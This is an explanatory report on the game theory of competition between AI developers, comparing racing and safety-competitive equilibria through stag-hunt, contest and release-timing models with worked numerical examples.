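# Racing or Competing on Safety: When Competition Between AI Developers Has One Stable Equilibrium and When It Has Several

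## What it means for the competition to have one stable outcome or several

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build and sell large AI models. Each decides how much time to spend testing and securing a model before release, while its rivals are making the same decision. Time spent on safety delays the release, but it may also win customers who would rather not buy an unsafe product. The competition can therefore settle in more than one way. In a racing equilibrium, every developer puts speed ahead of care because its rivals do. In a safety-competitive equilibrium, every developer is careful because a careless one would be worse off, mainly from losing customers.

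In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, advocated "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) records that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. It also describes an obstacle, since a firm that expects its competitors to carry on at full speed may see no point in holding back. Whether that reasoning is sound depends on what each firm gains and loses by slowing down or pressing ahead, given what its rivals do, which game theory studies.

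Real developers choose among many degrees of care. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, reduce these to two. A company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, including a willingness to delay a release or abandon a project, and defects otherwise. They concede that this is crude, since a company may also neglect safety without deciding to. Two options, which this report calls careful and fast, are still enough to show how the number of stable outcomes can change.

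### Nash equilibrium, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Two developers may both prefer a different outcome and still be in equilibrium, if neither gains by changing its choice unless the other does too. An equilibrium is stable if the players return to it after a small disturbance, such as a passing doubt about what the rival will do.

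The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game with a single bad equilibrium. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), each player receives R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T (temptation) and the cooperator S (sucker). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting is then better whatever the other player does, because a defector gets T instead of R if the other cooperates and P instead of S if the other defects. Both players therefore defect and receive P, although both would prefer R.

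Many people describe the AI race in these terms. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. In their example, a side gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone, though only the order of these numbers matters. They reject this order, arguing that racing brings catastrophic risks even to the winner and that winning may not bring the dominance that advocates of racing expect. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but think such certainty is implausible.

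A stag hunt is a game with two stable equilibria. In Rousseau's story, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) assigns a value of 4 to a shared stag, 3 to a hare and 0 to a failed stag hunt. Each hunter does best by hunting whatever the other hunts, so it is stable for both to hunt stag or for both to hunt hare. The payoff for mutual cooperation (R) exceeds the payoffs for defecting against a cooperator (T) and for mutual defection (P), and both of those exceed the payoff for cooperating alone (S). A player therefore has no incentive to exploit a cooperator, but still risks being the only one to cooperate.

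Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race between states for superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this kind. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a formula for the boundary. In its model, the value of no one building superintelligence is zero, the value of winning is W, and the loss if the winner's AI escapes control is D. If the other side holds back, racing is better than also holding back only when the probability of losing control is below W/(W + D). This boundary is 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 50 per cent if the two are equal in size.

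Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find a similar boundary with a different model in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other reaches AGI first with probability s, which is below one half. If either or both accelerate, both countries lose c in expected harm from catastrophe. When (0.5 − s)(A − B) is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When it is less than c, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria.

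People who disagree about which game describes the competition mostly disagree about how much the first mover gains and how much danger speed adds. They also tend to assume that both developers make the same estimates, and the outcome can depend heavily on that assumption. If one developer finds racing better whatever the other does, and the other knows this, the second developer's best reply is to race too, even if its own payoffs are those of a stag hunt. One developer that thinks the danger is negligible can therefore be enough to eliminate the equilibrium in which both are careful.

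### A game between two developers

The models above concern states and catastrophe. Companies also compete for customers, and a small example shows how that changes the analysis. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Two developers share a market worth 10, and each chooses to be fast or careful. If they make the same choice, they take 5 each. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast one gains a share f from the first-mover advantage, which is the lasting gain in market share or capability from releasing or arriving first. It also loses a share d to safety demand, which is the extra money or business that buyers give a developer because they believe its product is safer. Being careful costs 1 if both developers do it and 3 if only one does, because a lone careful developer has nobody to share tests and standards with. Being fast costs 2 in expected accidents.

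Only the difference between the two market forces matters, so let x = f − d. The table gives the payoff to a developer that makes the choice on the left.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 2 − x |
| Fast | 3 + x | 3 |

Against a careful rival, a developer gets 4 from being careful and 3 + x from being fast, so being careful is better if x is below 1. Against a fast rival, it gets 2 − x from being careful and 3 from being fast, so being careful is better only if x is below −1. If x is below −1, the only equilibrium is for both developers to be careful. If x is above 1, the only equilibrium is for both to be fast. Between −1 and 1, both outcomes are equilibria.

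In that middle range, a developer has to guess what its rival will do. Suppose it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful is p. Its expected payoff is then 4p + (2 − x)(1 − p) from care and (3 + x)p + 3(1 − p) from speed. Care is the better choice when p is above (1 + x)/2, which is called the tipping point.

| f | d | x | Fast developer against careful one | Tipping point | Equilibria |
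|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 against 2 | 0.5 | Both |
| 2.6 | 2 | 0.6 | 3.6 against 1.4 | 0.8 | Both |
| 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 against 0.5 | None | Racing only |
| 2 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 against 3.5 | None | Careful only |

In the top row the two market forces cancel, and a developer should be careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. Raising f to 2.6 leaves both equilibria in place, but a developer now needs to be more than 80 per cent confident that its rival will be careful. At f = 3.5 the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, and being fast is the better choice however confident the developer is that its rival will be careful. With f back at 2 and d at 3.5, being careful is the better choice even if the rival is sure to be fast.

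Askell and colleagues make the same comparison using variables instead of numbers, and derive five factors that favour cooperation. One is trust, which raises p. The other four are payoff changes that lower the tipping point: a larger gain from mutual care, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from being fast alone, and a worse result when everyone is fast. Customers who pay more for safe products and less for unsafe ones produce all four changes.

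When there are two equilibria, economists rank them in two ways. One equilibrium Pareto-dominates another if no player is worse off in it and at least one is better off. Here the careful equilibrium Pareto-dominates the racing one, because each developer gets 4 instead of 3. An equilibrium is risk-dominant if its strategy is the better choice for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to be careful or fast. Being careful is risk-dominant if the tipping point is below one half, and racing is risk-dominant if it is above. With f = 2.6, racing is risk-dominant, so a developer with no idea what its rival will do should be fast, even though both developers would prefer the careful outcome.

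Pareto dominance in this sense depends only on the players' payoffs. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war also traps companies in an outcome that is worse for all of them, but it benefits their customers. Conversely, much of the harm from AI may fall on people who are neither developers nor buyers. The table leaves out this harm, which is an externality because it falls outside the transaction and isn't reflected in the price. Two developers in the careful equilibrium might still be less careful than the public would want.

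### Why several equilibria need strategic complementarity

The middle range exists because of one assumption, that a developer bears an extra cost of 2 when it is careful and its rival is fast. Being fast instead of careful therefore changes its payoff by x − 1 against a careful rival and by x + 1 against a fast one.

Suppose instead that care reduces a developer's payoff by the same amount k whether its rival races or is careful. The gain from speed is then x + k − 2 in both cases. If it is positive, both developers race; if it is negative, both are careful. Two equilibria can coexist only when x equals 2 − k exactly, so that both developers are indifferent between racing and being careful.

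First-mover advantage and safety demand cannot create the middle region, where there are two equilibria, however large they are. Both shift business from one developer to the other, and in this example the amount is the same whether a developer is winning it from a careful rival or keeping it from a fast one. They can move the game from one region to another, but customers' preference for safety doesn't imply that there are two equilibria. The only equilibrium may be the careful one if safety demand is strong, or racing if it is weak.

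The middle region requires strategic complementarity, meaning that a choice is more worthwhile when rivals make it too. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, showed that several equilibria may arise under this condition, and that everyone often agrees on which is best. They studied the wider economy, but their reasoning also applies to competition between developers. John and Wolman (1999), in *Does State-Dependent Pricing Imply Coordination Failure?*, call complementarity "a necessary condition for multiplicity", but it does not guarantee several equilibria. When they extended an earlier model of firms' pricing over time, they found only weak complementarity and no sign of several equilibria. In the two-developer game, the middle region is as wide as the gap between the two costs of care. If the gap were 0.1, the region would be so narrow that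 a small change in the market would move the game across it.

Shared danger, like shared testing costs, is a source of complementarity, and it explains the RAND result. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, a country that accelerates while its rival is cautious brings the cost c on itself, but if the rival is already accelerating, the country bears c whatever it does. Caution is therefore more attractive when the rival is also cautious. For the same reason, mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c becomes.

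The result is different if the danger falls only on the developer that takes the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains such a game, in which each player develops either always safely or always unsafely. When the disaster risk is below about 0.52, unsafe play is the only equilibrium. Between 0.52 and 0.92 both are equilibria, and above 0.92 only safe play is. Fudenberg and Koh also find three regions, even though a disaster in their model ends both firms' profits. In their model, the firms keep adjusting their speed, and the leading firm can limit the danger by pausing on its own.

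Complementarity can also be reversed. A developer might gain most from being careful when its rival is fast, perhaps because it would then have all the cautious buyers to itself. The game could then resemble chicken, in which each driver wants to swerve only if the other goes straight. It would have two equilibria, each with one fast developer and one careful one. So having several equilibria requires complementarity only when all developers do the same thing in each equilibrium, as they do when they all race or all compete on safety.

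### Existence, stability and reachability

Writers on AI competition often conflate whether a careful equilibrium exists, whether it is stable, and whether developers can reach it from where they are. For example, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on superintelligence, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, says that "any arms control equilibrium" in a tight race "seems extremely unstable" because the incentive to race ahead and the fear that others will do so are too great. If the incentive alone would make one side break the agreement while its rival keeps it, the agreement was never an equilibrium, and only a change in payoffs can help. If a side would break the agreement only because it fears its rival will, the equilibrium exists, and the parties need a way to check on each other. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* takes the latter view and says that the hard part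 is "verification and assurance".

An equilibrium can also be unstable. With x at 0.6, the two-developer game has a third Nash equilibrium, in which each developer is careful with probability 0.8 and fast otherwise. Both choices then have an expected payoff of 3.48, so neither developer gains by changing. But if one of them comes to think its rival is 81 per cent likely to be careful, being careful becomes strictly better, and at 79 per cent being fast does. A slight change of opinion therefore moves play towards one of the two pure equilibria, where both developers are careful or both are fast, and play does not return to the mixed one. Both pure equilibria are stable, because a developer that is 95 per cent sure its rival will keep to its current choice will keep to its own.

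That stability makes the careful outcome hard to reach. Skyrms asks how a population of hare hunters could become stag hunters if players gradually adopt whichever strategy has had the highest payoff, and answers that "you can't". When nearly everyone hunts hare, hunting hare has the highest payoff, so any small shift toward stag dies out. Random mistakes will eventually move the population from either equilibrium to the other, but when mistakes are rare, it spends almost all its time in the risk-dominant equilibrium, which with Skyrms's payoffs is hunting hare.

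How much disturbance an equilibrium can absorb depends on its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which play ends up there. At x = 0.6, play reaches the careful outcome only if it starts in the top fifth of the range of p, and otherwise it ends in racing. Basins also depend on how players learn, so the payoffs alone don't determine where developers will end up. According to *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt*, a basin may in extreme cases be arbitrarily small under one learning rule and arbitrarily large under another.

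Repeated play, a common reply to this pessimism, can make cooperation an equilibrium but doesn't ensure that players reach it. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and supposes that after each round there is a 60 per cent chance of another. A player may always defect, or may cooperate until the other defects and then retaliate for good. Two retaliators can expect to earn 7.5 each, while a permanent defector who meets a retaliator earns 7, so cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, because two permanent defectors earn 5 each and a retaliator who meets one earns only 4. Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which a player does better by cooperating only if the chance that the other will cooperate is more than two-thirds.

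Skyrms describes some ways a group can move from hunting hare to hunting stag. In one, a central player interacts with everyone and changes strategy less often than the others. If this player switches to stag, everyone else will probably have followed within two rounds, though a switch back to hare spreads just as fast. In another, players learn whom to interact with, so stag hunters find one another and prosper, and the others imitate them. Developers cannot choose their rivals, but they can choose whom to share tests and standards with, and in the two-developer game this sharing is what lets both take care while giving up little.

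A temporary change in payoffs can also move both developers from one equilibrium to the other. Suppose both are racing, with a first-mover advantage f of 2.6 and safety demand d of 2. If d rose to 3, x would be −0.4 and they would keep racing, because racing would still be the best reply to a racing rival. If d rose above 3.6, x would fall below −1, the racing equilibrium would disappear, and both would become careful. They would stay careful if d then fell back to 2, because care is still the best reply to a careful rival. A smaller change would be enough to restart the race. With d at 2, a rise in f from 2.6 to anything above 3 would do so, and the race would continue after f returned to 2.6.

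## Contest models that predict a single outcome

In one family of formal models, a temporary change in payoffs cannot permanently move developers from racing to care. In these models, several developers compete for one prize, and each chooses once how much safety to give up for speed. The conditions of the race, such as the number of developers and the size of the prize, determine how careful they are. If a condition changes and later changes back, safety returns to its earlier level.

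### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model on which much of the later work builds. In the model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by choosing a lower s.

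A team receives 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity is also the size of the prize, because when the AI works, a team receives e more from winning than from losing.

The simplest version assumes that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams choose the same s, and one considers lowering its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning would rise by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se, so it would gain εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous if it won, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). Each team gains by cutting safety when all are above this level, and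 by adding safety when all are below it. When μ/(en) is 1 or more, they all choose complete safety.

This calculation also shows why the teams can't all settle at a second, safer level. As their common level of safety rises, a team gains more by undercutting it but loses the same amount. The model has no equivalent of the shared testing costs in the two-developer game, which made care cheaper for a developer when the other was also careful.

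If every team knows every capability, the most capable team wins, but it has to keep the runner-up from overtaking. If the leader chooses safety s and is ahead in capability by Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, which makes winning worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Conceding is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. The runner-up therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is at most Δ/e, and Armstrong and colleagues take Δ/e as the leader's choice, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

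Averaging over all possible leads gives the overall risk. When μ is below e, it is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

When μ is at least e, the formula has an additional term, (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ). For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk of disaster is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or about 42 per cent. The table gives the risk for this case and others, all with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
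|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Adding teams also raises the risk in every row, but it can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

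Armstrong and colleagues find a symmetric equilibrium, in which all teams follow the same rule, for the two versions with less information, but don't prove that it is the only equilibrium. The full-information version has more than one whenever enmity is below 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the runner-up could choose a safety level of 0.1 and the leader 0.3, and neither would gain by changing. The runner-up's choice is odd, because it would regret winning at 0.1. If runners-up never make such choices, only the formula's equilibrium, at 0.4, remains. The additional equilibria are all less safe than that one, so none is a safety-competitive outcome.

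The teams also choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that observing rivals and coordinating over time therefore play no role. A team cannot slow down, wait to see whether its rivals follow, and speed up again if they don't.

### More firms, and a prize of negative value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, add market structure to this kind of race. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting resources into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting them into safety lowers the risk of "doom", an existential catastrophe, but delays AGI's arrival.

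Their first result is that if more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction of its share to speed. The industry as a whole then moves faster, and AGI is more likely to end in doom when it arrives.

The second result is a critical market size above which a firm's expected value from reaching AGI is negative rather than positive. Firms race anyway. Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris 2026, an account of the paper from the policy school where two of the authors work).

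In an invented example, AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it goes well, doom is worth −200 to every firm, and the race has made the chance of doom 40 per cent. The winner's expected value is then 60 − 80 = −20. But a firm that stays out while its rivals build AGI anyway expects −80. If it can join without adding to the danger and has a one-in-four chance of winning, it expects 15 − 80 = −65. Joining is better, although every firm would prefer that nobody raced.

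All the firms staying out is not necessarily a second equilibrium, as it would be in a stag hunt, because the 40 per cent risk in the example results from racing. A firm with the field to itself could spend much more on safety. If that gave AGI a positive expected value, the firm would go ahead, and universal restraint would break down even if no firm feared its rivals.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a related result in a model where the timing of deployment matters. In that model, a higher catastrophic risk widens the range of conditions in which developers deploy even though the risk-adjusted value of deploying is negative. In both models, telling developers that the danger is greater than they thought may not slow them down if they expect to share it anyway.

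Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, more resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because the firms can then spend more on both speed and safety. A cap on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry.

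A firm that credibly commits to moving slowly is less likely to win the race, so its rivals lose less by spending on safety. They slow down too, and every firm may end up better off. This is a form of strategic complementarity, but the game isn't a stag hunt, because without the commitment the firm would want to speed up again once its rivals had slowed.

In their summary of results, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe one equilibrium division of resources, which shifts with market structure and policy, but they do not claim that it is unique. The firms in their model value safety because it lowers the risk of doom, and the summary mentions no customers who pay for safety.

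### How much faster labs go when they race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up development. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A lab that arrives earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

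In the baseline, racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the duration and the risk as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes the research share. Gan then works out how much arriving first must matter for labs to choose that share, and finds that a one-year head start must multiply a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

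The main output is the comparison with a common rule that sets the same research share for all three labs to maximise their joint payoff. Under that rule, capability research would fall to 0.06 per cent of computing power, takeoff would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent.

To explain the difference, Gan asks how large a reduction in danger would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. The measure of danger is the cumulative hazard, which adds up the hazard rate over the whole period. Under the common rule, labs accept the delay if it lowers cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points. Racing labs require about 8.3 points, which Gan divides into three parts:

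- Discounting accounts for 0.25 points, because labs would rather have their profits sooner. This part is the same under the common rule.
- The hazard externality accounts for 0.50 points. Each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.
- The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points, because a month's delay lowers a lab's odds of winning.

The table shows what happens when Gan removes one of these forces or changes the conditions of the race. The prize share is the part of the labs' total value at the end of takeoff that goes to the winner.

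| Conditions | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs, prize share 0.5 (baseline) | 50% | 75% |
| Baseline without the contest | 0.33% | 12% |
| Baseline without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 81% |
| Three racing labs, prize share 0.25 | 8.4% | 49% |
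| Three racing labs, prize share 0.75 | 95% | 81% |

Removing the contest alone eliminates 91 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. That figure overstates the contest's role, because the contest and the externality magnify each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger responds more strongly to any reward for speed. If Gan removes the externality first, the contest accounts for only 39 per cent of the difference, and the average of the two orders is 65 per cent. If the baseline chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 per cent.

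The effect of adding labs depends on how Gan assigns the hazard. In the table, the total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs, and each lab races harder as that number rises. If each new lab instead adds its own fixed amount of hazard, each lab may slow down as others enter. Total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

Full open publication would remove both the contest and the externality. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also advance the whole industry, so the lab would bear all the danger its research added. In the model, labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan stresses that real releases fall short of this ideal because they come with a delay, labs keep some research private, and foreign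 rivals can read what the labs publish.

Gan is less optimistic than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about one lab's restraint. If one lab alone adopts the 0.06 per cent share, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves. Small acts of restraint may even backfire. Near the symmetric equilibrium, rivals respond to them by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the value each lab keeps whether or not it wins, and by speeding up if the prize is small. The baseline lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, where rivals do neither.

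Raising safety spending also reduces the risk much less if speed isn't limited. If every lab had to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5, racing labs would raise capability research to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 per cent. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, the chance would be 4 per cent. For this reason Gan doesn't expect the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits from September 2026, to slow the race.

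All these numbers depend on the assumption that waiting makes AI safer because safety research accumulates. If safety research added no knowledge during takeoff, slower development would only lengthen the labs' exposure to danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

Gan compares symmetric equilibria and checks numerically that no lab would gain by deviating, but doesn't prove that they are unique. Two assumptions leave only one candidate for a symmetric equilibrium. The first is that a month's head start improves a lab's odds by the same amount whether the other labs are all slow or all fast, so the reward for speed is constant. The second is that delay prevents more danger the faster the labs are going. The benefit of slowing down therefore rises as the labs speed up together, and it equals the reward for speed at only one pace.

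The second assumption can fail. When takeoff lasts only nine months at full speed, the benefit of delay peaks when labs devote 16 per cent of their computing power to research, and declines as they devote more. A lab whose rivals choose 50 per cent would do better either by slowing almost to zero or by going as fast as it can. The argument for a single symmetric outcome therefore no longer applies in this case, but this alone doesn't establish that there are two.

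### What the size of the prize changes

A larger prize makes the single equilibrium in the contest models less safe, whereas a larger first-mover advantage in the two-developer game could eliminate the careful equilibrium. With two teams, μ = 1 and no information about capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives complete safety when enmity is 0.5, a safety level of 0.67 when it is 0.75, and 0.5 when it is 1. Similarly, in Gan's results, capability research rises from 8.4 per cent to the 95 per cent maximum as the prize share goes from 0.25 to 0.75.

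Sharing the prize has the opposite effect. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extend the model of Armstrong and colleagues by having the winner pledge to donate part of its profits to good causes. The losers gain something from the donations, so losing is less bad and enmity is in effect lower. If the winner gives away half its profits, and the firms value the donations as highly as their own profits, an enmity of 1 has the same effect as an enmity of 0.5. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, with μ = 1, this reduces the risk of disaster from 67 to 42 per cent. To get firms to join, Bova and colleagues suggest that the pledge take effect only if every competitor signs it.

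A policy that works by changing the prize therefore has to stay in place. If the firms abandoned the pledge before choosing their safety levels, the risk would return to 67 per cent.

Demand for safety could change these results, but neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Gan includes it in the payoffs. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams care only about who wins and whether there is a disaster. In Gan's model, labs use computing power to serve customers, but the revenue doesn't count towards their payoffs. Gan lists this among the omissions that could alter the speed of the race.

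## Models of when to release: how the first-mover advantage changes the number of equilibria

Developers choose how careful to be in the contest models, but in other models they choose when to release. A developer that delays a product has more time to test it, but a rival may take the market in the meantime. In these timing models, the first-mover advantage affects both how early developers release and how many equilibria there are.

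### Two firms and two release dates

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that each have an AI product ready. Each firm can release its product in the first of two periods or wait until the second. The product is unsafe with probability λ. A firm with the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe product, and pays L in liability if its product is unsafe. When both firms sell, each one's revenue and liability are proportional to its market share. Firms weight second-period profits by δ.

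Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, and a firm withdraws an unsafe one after the first period. A firm that waits runs a beta test, which detects an unsafe product with probability β and never flags a safe one. The two firms' risks have correlation ρ, so they are independent at ρ = 0, and at ρ = 1 the products are either both safe or both unsafe. If one firm releases a safe product early and the other joins it in the second period, the early firm keeps a share k of the market, where k is between one half and 1. Choi and colleagues attribute this advantage to the data that users generate, the way a better model helps build the next one, and the cost to customers of switching.

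A firm that released alone would expect to earn

Es = (1 − λ) − λL

in the first period. If Es is positive, releasing early is better whatever the rival does. If Es is negative, a firm loses money at first by releasing early, and would do so only for the sake of the second period.

Suppose that the beta test is perfect (β = 1). The second-period gain from having released first is then

Ep = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − 1/2).

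The two factors in λ multiply to the probability that both products are safe. The firms compete in the second period with unequal shares only in that case. If the rival's product is unsafe, a firm with a safe one gets the whole market in the second period, whether or not it released early.

Against a rival that waits, releasing early changes a firm's payoff by Es + Ep. Against a rival that releases early, it changes the payoff by Es/2 + Ep, because the two firms split the market and so split the expected first-period loss. With Es negative, there are three possibilities:

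- If Ep is above |Es|, both firms release early, whatever each expects of the other.
- If Ep is between |Es|/2 and |Es|, it is an equilibrium for both to release early and also for both to wait.
- If Ep is below |Es|/2, both firms wait, whatever each expects of the other.

The middle case exists because a rival's early release halves a firm's own cost of releasing early, a form of strategic complementarity. Choi and colleagues call it a "race to the bottom" when both firms release early although their joint profits would be highest if neither did. In the middle case, they attribute the race to fear of missing out, since each firm would wait if it expected the other to wait.

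### How the equilibria change with the early firm's share

The table gives one firm's expected payoff over both periods when λ = 0.2, L = 5, δ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. A firm that releases alone expects 0.8 in first-period revenue and 1 in liability, so Es is −0.2. The probability that both products are safe is 0.72, so Ep is 0.72(k − 1/2).

| k | Ep | Both wait | It releases alone | Both release early | It waits, rival releases | Equilibria |
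|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.072 | 0.44 | 0.312 | 0.34 | 0.368 | Waiting only |
| 0.7 | 0.144 | 0.44 | 0.384 | 0.34 | 0.296 | Both |
| 0.8 | 0.216 | 0.44 | 0.456 | 0.34 | 0.224 | Racing only |

The payoffs form a stag hunt at k = 0.7 and a prisoner's dilemma at k = 0.8. Both outcomes are equilibria when k is between about 0.64 and 0.78, and the tipping point rises quickly within this range. At k = 0.7, a firm should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 44 per cent likely to wait, but at k = 0.75 that likelihood must be more than 80 per cent.

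In this example, the firms wait because they would have to pay for accidents. Customers do nothing to sustain the waiting equilibrium, so the outcome is careful but not safety-competitive.

The middle range also depends on how liability works. Suppose a firm with an unsafe product owes 5 even if it has only half the market. When both firms release early, each expects 0.4 in first-period revenue and 1 in liability, so it loses 0.6 instead of 0.1. Releasing early is now less attractive to a firm if its rival does so too. If k is above 0.78, one firm releases early and the other waits, and if k is lower, both wait. Damages owed to each harmed customer would fit Choi and colleagues' assumption, but a fixed fine for each unsafe product would not.

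### Similar products and imperfect tests

Racing becomes more likely as the two products become more similar. At k = 0.8 with independent risks, both products are safe with probability 0.64, so Ep is 0.192 and waiting is still an equilibrium. Waiting is no longer an equilibrium when the risks are correlated at ρ = 0.5, because a firm whose product is safe is then more likely to face a rival whose product is also safe, and so has more to gain from a head start. Choi and colleagues think this matters for AI because many systems derive from a small number of foundation models and may share those models' flaws.

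An imperfect test can also eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms wait. If the test in the example catches 90 per cent of unsafe products, a firm that waits may still release an unsafe one in the second period. At k = 0.7, each firm's payoff when both wait falls from 0.44 to 0.359, while a firm that releases alone still gets about 0.38. Releasing early is now better whatever the rival does, although both firms would still prefer that both waited. If the test catches only 80 per cent, each firm gets 0.284 when both wait and 0.34 when both release early. Both firms then prefer early release to waiting, though it may still leave the public worse off.

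When the products are very similar, a firm can also learn about its own product by watching what happens to its rival's. Suppose that ρ = 1, k = 0.6 and the test catches 88 per cent of unsafe products, with the other numbers unchanged. A firm that waits while its rival releases learns for certain whether its own product is safe, and its expected payoff is 0.32. Each firm gets 0.30 if both release early and 0.287 if both wait, and a firm that releases alone gets 0.28. Both therefore wait, although each would earn more if both released early. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which early release is the cooperative choice.

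Choi and colleagues call this outcome insufficient entry. It can occur even when the risks are independent, because a firm that waits has the market to itself if its rival's product fails. But "insufficient" refers to the firms' profits. When an accident would greatly harm society, Choi and colleagues find that the public is best off if both firms wait, unless the second period counts for much more than the first.

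They set L and δ to 1 and vary the other quantities to find when each problem arises. As λ rises from one half, the typical problem changes from racing to insufficient entry. When λ is above about 0.73, neither firm releases early, which also maximises their joint profits. A larger k can turn insufficient entry into racing only if λ is below two-thirds. These results assume that firms coordinate on the better equilibrium when there are two. If they may end up in the worse one, racing is possible under a much wider range of conditions.

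### When buyers reward a track record

Choi and colleagues remark that k can also be read as a premium for safety. If a firm that released early is still selling in the second period, its product has proved safe in use, while a late entrant's product has usually passed only an imperfect test. Buyers who want proven safety may therefore prefer the firm that released first.

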